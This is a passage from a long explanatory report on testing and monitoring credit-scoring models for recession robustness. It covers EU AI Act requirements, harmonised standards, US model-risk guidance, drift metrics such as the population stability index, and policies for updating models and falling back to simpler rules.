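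One sensible reading is a minimum performance at a stated level of confidence. Say the lender requires an AUC of at least 0.75 with 95% confidence, and the model scores 0.78 on the test loans. If the test set has 20,000 loans and 400 defaults, the lower confidence limit is about 0.757 and the model passes. If it has 5,000 loans and 100 defaults, the limit is about 0.735 and the model fails with the same score.

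*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Alves, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The developer sets limits for acceptable performance, draws a random sample from each important group of cases, and estimates a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test cases and recalculating the result. The developer then combines the average performance and its variability into a single number, called a capability index. Alves tried the procedure on two industrial systems and interviewed AI experts about it, so the study is better evidence that the method is usable than that its confidence intervals are accurate.

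Ordinary bootstrapping treats loans as independent, so it would understate the uncertainty for loans from one recession. In the example with 100,000 loans and an r of 0.01, its interval for the default rate would be about 32 times too narrow. The lender could resample whole recessions instead of single loans, but three recessions allow only ten different samples.

Article 9 also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which don't include the lender's own losses. Providers must reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks of these kinds, as far as they can through design or technical information, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". A test that counts only defaults among accepted borrowers therefore misses much of the relevant risk, since it can't show how many people the model would wrongly turn away in a recession.

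### Who judges the evidence

Some high-risk systems are checked for compliance by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, but credit scoring systems are not. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, go through internal control. Under that procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation.

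The provider therefore chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. A supervisor may see the evidence only when it asks for the file, perhaps years later and after something has gone wrong. The Commission can require notified bodies to assess these systems if internal control works badly, but it must also consider whether there are enough of them to do the work.

A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. A recession changes the borrowers but not the system, so on a plain reading it doesn't require a new assessment, even if the old test results no longer describe how the model performs. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

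Many models may also remain exempt from the rules for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing delays with standards and national authorities in its recitals. Systems already in use by the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that released a scoring model in 2026 could keep using it through a recession in 2029 without doing the assessment, while a competitor that replaced its model with a better one after the new date would have to do it.

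Banks also have to follow older rules on managing credit risk. In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the Act with EU banking and payments law. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but it expected that combining the two sets of rules would take banks some effort. Article 9 of the Act makes this easier by letting firms include its requirements in risk procedures they already have under other EU law.

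Combined procedures should still use a separate test for each purpose. Suppose a bank responds to a downturn by rejecting all self-employed applicants. Its losses fall, which may satisfy a supervisor concerned with capital. But if only 18% of those applicants would have defaulted, as in the earlier example, 82% of the rejections were mistakes from the applicants' point of view.

### What Article 15 leaves to the provider

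A provider that decides to test for a recession must also choose how to measure the result. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that researchers usually measure robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy under normal and disturbed conditions, so a model can look more robust on one metric than on another. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider. In the first example of a recession, which doubled every borrower's risk, a provider that reported the AUC could show a slight improvement, while one that reported calibration would have to disclose that twice as many people defaulted as the model predicted.

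"Consistent" performance is equally open to interpretation. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean a low variance of the metric over time, and call for standards that specify how low. But variance doesn't reflect when the bad years occur. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.80 in each of five good years and 0.65 in a recession, while another alternates between 0.72 and 0.83 for six years. Both average 0.775 with nearly the same variance, but only the first performs unusually badly in a recession, when the lender needs it. If a model's record includes no recession, low variance shows only that its performance was similar across good years.

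Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act regulates whole systems, whereas most research tests models. They argue that a provider has to assess each component and then combine the results. When incomes were missing in the earlier fault tests, the software that filled the gaps caused the harm, so a test of the scoring model alone would have missed it.

The law requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, and one interpretation uses the stricter phrase "as resilient as possible" to decide how much is enough. It softens that standard by taking into account the system's purpose, the state of the art and the acceptable remaining risk. This seems a fair reading, but it leaves a supervisor with little to enforce. A lender could argue that because no known method guarantees performance in a recession, a model without such a guarantee is as resilient as possible.

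### Standards still in preparation

Harmonised standards could settle some of these questions, but a published standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has checked that it reflects the law and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, listing accuracy and robustness separately. In October 2025 the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures as temporary. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the quality management standard as published by July 2026. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for comment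 in May. The table shows the status of the standards most relevant to testing.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In preparation |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In preparation |
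| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

Until 2026, Part 2 of the 18229 series covered accuracy and robustness together, so older documents may describe it that way. Part 2 now covers transparency, but one of DIN's records still has the old title above a description of the new contents. A lender that orders "Part 2: Accuracy and robustness" may therefore receive a document on transparency.

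The published standard on quality management can help a lender organise its tests, record who approved them and keep the results, but it can't make up for missing data. Providers that want a harmonised standard for robustness have to wait for Part 5, and then for the Commission to review it. The duties begin only 16 months after the start of the Part 5 project.

### American guidance

American supervisors have been reviewing banks' models for much longer, and they recently loosened their approach. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7, which banks had followed since 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

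It describes validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limits. Banks should generally do this before first use. If an urgent business need forces them to start earlier, they should consider controls, such as a cap on how much they use the model. Validation has three components:

- Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, its assumptions and the choice of data. A validator could object at this stage that six years of growth can't show how borrowers behave in a slump.
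- Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. The bank can do this with past loans during development and with new ones later, and it may adjust or rebuild the model if the errors go beyond the limits it has set.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

The guidance lists out-of-time tests among those a developer may run, and these are closer to a recession test than anything in Article 9. It also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review of the model by experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. This is a useful safeguard against developers judging their own models, although the experts can work for the same bank.

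Another recommendation concerns the risks that models share. A bank might use one model to accept borrowers, a second to set interest rates and a third to decide how much money to hold against losses. If all three were trained on the same six years of data, all three could be wrong in the same recession. Each model would still look good in its own test report, so the supervisor would have to ask what data they have in common.

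The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely, but they may find it harder to object to a weak test before harm occurs. The AI Act, by contrast, at least makes testing against a threshold compulsory.

The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a traditional scoring formula but not an agent that reads payslips and passes the income to that formula, although an error by the agent could change the score. Banks should apply their general risk management to such tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the regulator of national banks adopted the guidance, announced that the agencies would request information on banks'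 use of AI "in the near future". It also withdrew the regulator's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

### Fresh samples from a defined population

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) that statistical tests should be the core of every conformity assessment. They criticise the draft AI Act for producing a great deal of documentation without requiring a testable level of quality, and much of their criticism still applies to the final version. One of them works for a certification company, which would presumably gain business from such tests, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

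They ask for three things:

1. A description of the population in which the system will work, precise enough for an outsider to draw a random case from it.
2. Minimum performance requirements, derived from the harm that mistakes could do.
3. A test on independent random cases, drawn after training, about which neither the model nor its developers had any information.

The last requirement rules out fixed test sets. Once providers need to pass a known test, information about it gets into their models, even if nobody trains on it directly. This is a serious problem for recession tests, because the records of the housing crash are in effect a fixed test set that developers have studied for well over a decade. A supervisor could reduce the problem by keeping some loan records from a past recession secret and running each lender's model on them, but it would still be testing every lender on the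 same few recessions.

A supervisor who sees only the successful tests can be misled, even if every test uses fresh cases. Suppose a lender builds 14 versions of its system, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and runs each one on a new set of 3,000 tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all its tests, so the chance that at least one version does so is 51%. A test report should therefore include the number of versions the lender tried.

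The provider of a chest X-ray system could meet all three demands, for example by defining the population as adult patients at certain hospitals with certain machines. The lender would have difficulty defining the population. "People who apply online for a five-year loan in this country" is precise enough to sample from today, but the sample would represent borrowers only under today's conditions.

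The lender might set a boundary of the kind the Act's recitals suggest, and stop using the model when unemployment reaches 7%. This would protect later applicants but not the loans already made, because a loan made at 4% unemployment can still be outstanding three years later at 10%, and the lender can't reverse its decision to lend. Such a boundary works for a system whose answers are already right or wrong when it gives them, such as one that reads X-rays.

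*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a method for describing the population more exactly. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Developers list the kinds of situation in the domain and assign each a probability. They stop subdividing these categories once they can treat the cases within each one as alike. The probabilities help determine how many tests are enough. The test cases must cover every important category in the right proportions.

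The weak point in the lender's estimate is the share of time it assumes the economy will be in recession. If its model has an error rate of 5% in good years and 15% in recessions, the average is 6.5% when recessions take up 15% of the time and 8% when they take up 30%. Nobody knows what that share will be over the next five years, and the lender doesn't know the model's error rate in a recession either. But the method requires the lender to write down both numbers, so a supervisor can question them.

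Nessler and colleagues concede that certification has no solution for distribution shift, and that valid measures for cases outside the defined population are often very hard to design. Their proposal is convincing for conditions a provider can sample, and it would stop a provider from presenting a convenient set of old cases as proof of general quality. For a recession, it mainly identifies what evidence is missing.

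### General standards or one for each sector

The people who write the robustness standard have to decide how specific to make it. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, wants a few general standards for all sectors, with special rules only where strictly necessary. It also wants these standards to be clear enough to guide the choice of tests for a particular use. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both that general and that clear, and note that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies allows rules for particular uses.

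There is still a good case for general standards. Tamponi and colleagues accept that they are quicker to write and easier to keep up to date. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) adds that with shared methods, providers don't each have to construct their own argument for compliance, and authorities can assess many systems in the same way. A separate standard for every use could also impose different duties on similar products for no good reason.

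But the same paper states that general standards "cannot fix domain thresholds". It proposes general rules on risk management and testing, with sector profiles that set operating conditions and criteria for passing. Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in more detail. For each domain, a standard would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. Standards bodies would keep a repository of tests and benchmarks, and providers could add methods and experience to it between official updates.

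The repository could help small providers that have never run a robustness test. But providers can prepare for a public benchmark, which is the objection to fixed test sets. The repository can avoid this problem by publishing methods, such as how to damage a form or replay a recession, while the test cases stay secret or come from new samples.

Credit scoring shows which decisions belong in a general standard and which belong in a standard for one sector. A general standard could require every provider to set its limits before testing, report how many versions it tried, and say how many separate episodes its evidence covers. Those rules make sense for both X-rays and loans. But a general standard couldn't settle whether a paused payment counts as a default, whether the housing crash is a fair test for small consumer loans, or whether lenders should report calibration as well as the AUC. Unless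 a standard for credit settles those questions first, lenders will answer them in whatever way suits them.

The old plan for Part 2 might have covered some of this, because DIN described it as general requirements plus a method for adapting them to particular domains and applications. The new accuracy part is to cover AI systems without being specific to any sector. If the robustness part is equally general, it will probably contain little about recessions, and supervisors will have to judge lenders' claims one at a time.

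### Claims in a test report

The table sorts claims a lender might make by the evidence each claim requires. The figures come from examples in this and earlier sections.

| Claim | Can a test report support it? | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than 0.1% of forms damaged in these ways lead to a wrong decision." | Yes, with 95% confidence | 3,000 random tests without a failure |
| "The risk score never falls when a borrower's debts rise." | Yes | A proof that covers every possible input |
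| "The model ranked borrowers well in the housing crash." | Yes | Loans from the crash with known outcomes, which the developers didn't use to build the model |
| "If more self-employed people apply, 3.6% of borrowers will default." | Under an assumption | People with the same details default as often as before |
| "The error rate will stay below 25%." | Under an assumption | No kind of case becomes more than five times as common |
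| "In a one-in-twenty bad year, 6.2% of borrowers will default." | Under an assumption | The Vasicek formula holds with an average risk of 2% and a ρ of 0.15 |
| "There is a 75% chance that the next recession will do no more damage than the last three." | Under an assumption | The four recessions are exchangeable |
| "The model can cope with any faulty input." | No | The tests cover only the faults that someone listed or generated |
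| "The AUC will fall by no more than 0.03 in the next recession." | No | The outcomes don't exist yet, and past recessions set no upper limit |
| "The model will perform consistently throughout its lifecycle." | No | Nobody has defined the terms, and the conditions are unknown |
| "The model is robust." | No | The claim doesn't specify what must hold steady, or against what |

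## Detecting failure after release

Once a model is in use, the lender receives evidence that no earlier test could provide. An unannounced change to a credit bureau code is visible in the next day's forms, but the full effect of a rise in defaults may take two years to appear. Post-market monitoring, the collection and review of performance data after release, relies on three signals: the mix of applicants, the model's scores and the borrowers' repayments.

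### The mix of applicants

Lenders commonly track the mix with the population stability index. They sort applicants into groups, such as income bands, and compare each group's share of new applicants with its share when they built the model:

index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the salaried share falls from 80% to 60% and the self-employed share rises from 20% to 40%, the salaried group adds −0.20 × ln(0.60 / 0.80) = 0.058 and the self-employed group adds 0.20 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.139, for an index of about 0.20. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule of thumb: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

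The table compares this change, from the earlier two-group example, with one in which the mix stays the same and every default rate triples.

| | Stability index | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix moves from 80/20 to 60/40 | 0.20 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Mix stays at 80/20, default rates triple | 0 | 2.8% | 8.4% |

The index detects covariate shift (a change in the inputs) but not concept shift (a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome). It can therefore rise while the model is still accurate, or stay at zero when the model is badly wrong. In a recession, concept shift is usually the greater risk to a lender.

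It can also rise when the borrowers' risk has not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that looks up everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign. Each lookup counts as a credit enquiry, so a model that treats several recent enquiries as a warning sign now rates many people as riskier. The alarm is useful here only if someone investigates the cause before retraining the model.

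The usual cut-offs for the population stability index ignore sample size. With ten groups and 100 applications a month, chance pushes the index above 0.1 in roughly a third of months. With 10,000 applications, chance rarely produces an index above 0.002, so an index of 0.02 reflects a real change even though it is well below the 0.1 cut-off. Near a cut-off, the result can depend on chance. In one simulation in *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the index averaged more than the 0.25 cut-off but fell below it in 27.5% of samples.

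*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives standard errors for the index, so a lender can test whether a change is more than chance. The lender also needs to judge whether the change is large enough to matter, because a test can detect very small changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%.

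Small groups can also make the index infinite, as happens if the lender had no delivery riders in its old data and one applies. A related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but it responds less to real changes.

### The model's scores

The lender can calculate the same index for the scores. This condenses the whole form into one number and largely leaves out fields that barely affect the model. But changes in different fields can cancel out. In the earlier fault test that combined monthly incomes with missing ones, as many people entered the safe group as left it, so the index would be zero, although the AUC fell by 0.026. The monthly incomes alone made the lender turn away 100 people, but the index would be only 0.01.

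A count of blank income fields would have exposed the missing incomes on the first day, and a cluster of implausibly low incomes would have exposed the other fault. The lender therefore needs to monitor individual fields as well as scores. Monitoring improves most on testing here, because a sudden jump in blanks or zeros is visible even if nobody thought to test for that fault.

Neither signal can reveal a change in how borrowers with the same form behave, since the model calculates its scores from the forms.

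### Waiting for borrowers to default

Outcomes would reveal the tripled default rate, because 84 of 1,000 loans default when the model predicted 28, far more than chance could explain. But as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, a lender can compare predicted and actual defaults only after the outcome period ends. If a default means falling seriously behind within 24 months, loans made in January 2028 will not have complete outcomes until January 2030.

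Early arrears, meaning payments missed soon after a loan starts, give a faster signal. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 borrowers normally miss a payment in their first three months, of whom 10 later default and 20 catch up. If defaults triple with the same timing and 20 borrowers still catch up, early arrears rise to 50 per 1,000. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month could see this rise about four months after the recession began.

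A lender that makes 200 loans a month would see the number in early arrears rise from 6 to 10, and chance alone produces ten or more in about one month in twelve. Early arrears can also rise because a batch of direct debits failed, or stay low because forbearance lets people pause their payments. And if a recession starts when a loan is a year old, its first three months of payments won't reflect the recession. The lender should therefore compare loans of every age with earlier loans at the same age, for example loans now in their fifteenth month with loans that reached their fifteenth month in a good year.

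### When the recorded defaults mislead

Even complete records can be hard to interpret. A recorded default is only a stand-in for a borrower's real credit risk, and its reliability can change. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*. They trained three kinds of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They fixed their thresholds and most of their rules for interpretation before looking at the results.

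The recorded default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers slightly better on the 2016 loans than on held-out loans from 2013, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66. Training on 2016 loans instead raised the AUC by only 0.008 to 0.016. However, the original models were poorly calibrated. When Shoeibi and colleagues sorted the loans into ten groups by predicted risk, predicted and actual default rates differed by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Multiplying every borrower's odds of default by a single factor reduced this gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

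This suggests that a lender in the same position should correct its probabilities before it pays for a new model. But Shoeibi and colleagues chose the factor using the actual default rate in 2016, which a lender would not have known when it made those loans.

They also altered some of the 2016 outcomes according to a rule, to test whether their protocol could detect concept shift, a change in the link between features and outcomes. The protocol responded clearly only to the largest alteration, which changed 9.2% of outcomes, and only for one of the three kinds of model. A smaller concept shift could have gone unnoticed.

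The rise in defaults may be partly an artefact, because the dataset leaves out loans that were still running when the records ended. Suppose 150 of 1,000 recent borrowers have defaulted, 500 have repaid in full and 350 are still paying on time. Leaving out those 350 gives a default rate of 150 out of 650, or 23%. If all 350 go on to repay, the true rate is 15%. Shoeibi and colleagues couldn't check whether the missing loans explained any of the rise, because the data don't include each loan's length or end date. A lender has both for its own loans, so it can avoid the problem.

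### When to update the model

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compare ways to respond to monitoring results. They used 1,347,681 loans made between 2007 and 2018, trained an initial model on those made before 2010, and evaluated four policies on each of the nine following years. They set the cost of retraining at 5 units and the cost of recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the model, at 1. They define volatility as the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

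| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. Its total cost of 12 units seems to include the initial training, since these updates account for only 7. The policy achieved about 60% of the gain in AUC from yearly retraining, at roughly a quarter of the cost. Yearly recalibration reduced the average error but made performance less steady, probably because each correction fitted the peculiarities of the previous year.

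The claim that triggered updates give the steadiest performance is weaker. Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger levels to give low volatility over the same nine years for which they report the result. The 95% interval for the triggered policy, 0.026 to 0.069, is also almost the same as the one for yearly retraining, 0.028 to 0.066. And a model that performs equally poorly every year has zero volatility, so low volatility doesn't imply good performance.

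They also assume that each year's defaults are known as soon as the year ends, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If default is measured over 24 months, a lender retraining in January 2016 would have to use loans from 2011 to 2013.

Another weakness of their trigger is that it first measures how far the applicants' features have moved and does nothing if the change is small, whatever has happened to calibration. If default rates tripled while the mix of applicants stayed the same, the rule would leave the model unchanged, even if the lender had recorded every default. A lender could correct this by letting bad outcomes trigger a review even when the features have barely moved.

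### What a lender can decide in advance

A lender that can't predict how its model will perform in a recession can still plan its response to one. The first step is to state the model's operating range before release. If unemployment stayed between 4% and 5% throughout the training data, the lender has no evidence about how the model performs at 8%. After release, the lender can check whether unemployment is still within that range. Because unemployment isn't on the application form, this check can warn the lender even when the forms and scores look normal.

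But it would have raised a false alarm about mortgages during the pandemic, and probably no alarm when models of subprime default began to fail during the boom. The lender therefore needs several triggers, each with an agreed response. Here is a hypothetical plan.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or implausible fields | Twice the usual share in a day | Hold the affected forms and check the data feed |
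| Stability index | Above 0.1 and more than chance | Find the cause within a month |
| Unemployment | Above 5%, the highest in the training data | Lend less, and have staff review large loans |
| Early arrears | 50 per 1,000 instead of 30 | Switch to the fallback rule |
| Completed defaults | 50% above the prediction | Recalibrate or retrain under the agreed plan |

The fallback rule might allow only loans of up to €3,000 to people whose repayments would take less than a tenth of their income. This limits the damage from each mistake, whatever the cause. It also turns away people who would have repaid a larger loan, so the plan should state when the rule ends. If the lender derived the rule from data from the same six good years, it may fail along with the model.

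If people are to take over from the model, the lender needs enough staff. Handling 1,000 applications a month at half an hour each takes 500 hours, or three to four full-time loan officers. They can find out things that the application form doesn't show, but a lender that dismissed its officers when it bought the model can't bring them back at short notice.

### Monitoring and fallbacks in the AI Act

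Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks, to check that it still complies (European Commission, *Article 72*). Providers must write the monitoring plan before release because it is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements for credit scoring apply. Banks and other regulated financial institutions may build the plan into their existing monitoring if the protection is equivalent.

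The article doesn't name any signals or set a deadline for noticing a problem. A provider could therefore appear diligent throughout a recession by tracking the stability index every month and reporting no alarms. A software company that sells a scoring model depends on lenders for repayment records, so it should secure access to those records in the sales contract.

Article 15 adds that providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fallback rule fits that description. AESIA goes further, saying that a system must be ready to stop in a controlled way if its provider can't adequately guarantee robustness. The recital it relies on mentions stopping only as one possible measure, so this is more good advice than a legal duty.

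The article also requires providers to reduce feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. A model that wrongly rejects all self-employed loan applicants creates such a loop, because the lender then has no repayment records from them that could correct the next version.

It is unclear whether this provision covers a model that staff retrain once a year. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". AESIA's guide also counts updates that a provider makes in planned steps with newly collected data. The definition of continued learning also determines which planned updates are exempt from a new conformity assessment.

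### Plans for updates

The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned updates. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the predetermined change control plans of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the most developed model. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a medical device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

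The FDA asks that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer must identify anything that triggers retraining, such as drift in the data, and set acceptance criteria beforehand. It compares each new version with both the original and the previous one. If the manufacturer can't resolve the reason a new version fails, it must record the failure and not release that version. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application.

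*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. Such plans are still rare. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found them for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025.

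A lender could copy the format, but a credit-scoring provider assesses its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a device maker's. Doctors can also often diagnose new patients in time to test an update, while the lender's latest complete loan outcomes are two years old. A model retrained during a recession would therefore have to pass its acceptance test on loans from before the recession. The test might reject a version that suits the new conditions and approve one that doesn't.

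The lender could plan a simpler change for this case, such as multiplying every borrower's predicted odds of default by up to three when early arrears point to a tripling of defaults. With the 80/20 mix, tripling the odds raises the predicted default rate from 2.8% to 7.8%, close to the actual 8.4%. This change wouldn't help in a recession that mainly hit borrowers the model rates as safe.

### The first borrowers

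One objection to monitoring is that it finds a failure only after it has harmed someone. If a lending model fails in a recession, the first borrowers take on debts they can't repay. The lender learns of the problem from their defaults and can protect later borrowers, but the first borrowers didn't agree to take part in an experiment.

The size of this group depends on choices the lender makes before release. In the example, the tripled default rate produces 56 more defaults per 1,000 loans than the model predicts. The table shows how many loans are made between the start of the recession and the alarm if the lender waits for outcomes from 1,000 loans before acting.

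| Loans a month | Signal | Months until the alarm | Loans made by then | Defaults above the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24-month outcomes | 25 | 25,000 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | Early arrears | 4 | 4,000 | 224 |
| 200 | Early arrears | 8 | 1,600 | 90 |

Limiting loan volume slows detection, because the lender needs five months to make 1,000 loans, but it still reduces the harm by more than half. No alarm can help people who already have outstanding loans when the recession begins, and the limit means there are fewer of them. Part of this benefit disappears if the other 800 applicants a month get loans under an older system that fails in the same way. If they get no loan, the limit harms those who would have repaid.

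Staged release, in which the lender starts with a small share of applicants and expands if results are good, is less effective at detecting failures that appear only in a recession. A lender that began in 2028 and expanded through two more good years would pass every stage and reach full volume just before a recession began. The method works well for failures that exist from the first day, such as a misread field or the loss of an experienced loan officer's judgement. If the lender assigns applicants at random to the old and new systems, it can also tell whether poor results come from the model or the economy, because both systems face the same economic conditions.

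The objection therefore doesn't rule out release, especially since the loan officers or older model that would otherwise decide may have no better record in recessions. But it gives the lender a reason to keep limiting the volume of loans after the trial stages end, and to set money aside to reduce the debts of borrowers whom the model should have turned away. Neither measure helps applicants whom the model wrongly rejects. Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants would reveal some of these mistakes, but any who defaulted would also be harmed by the test.
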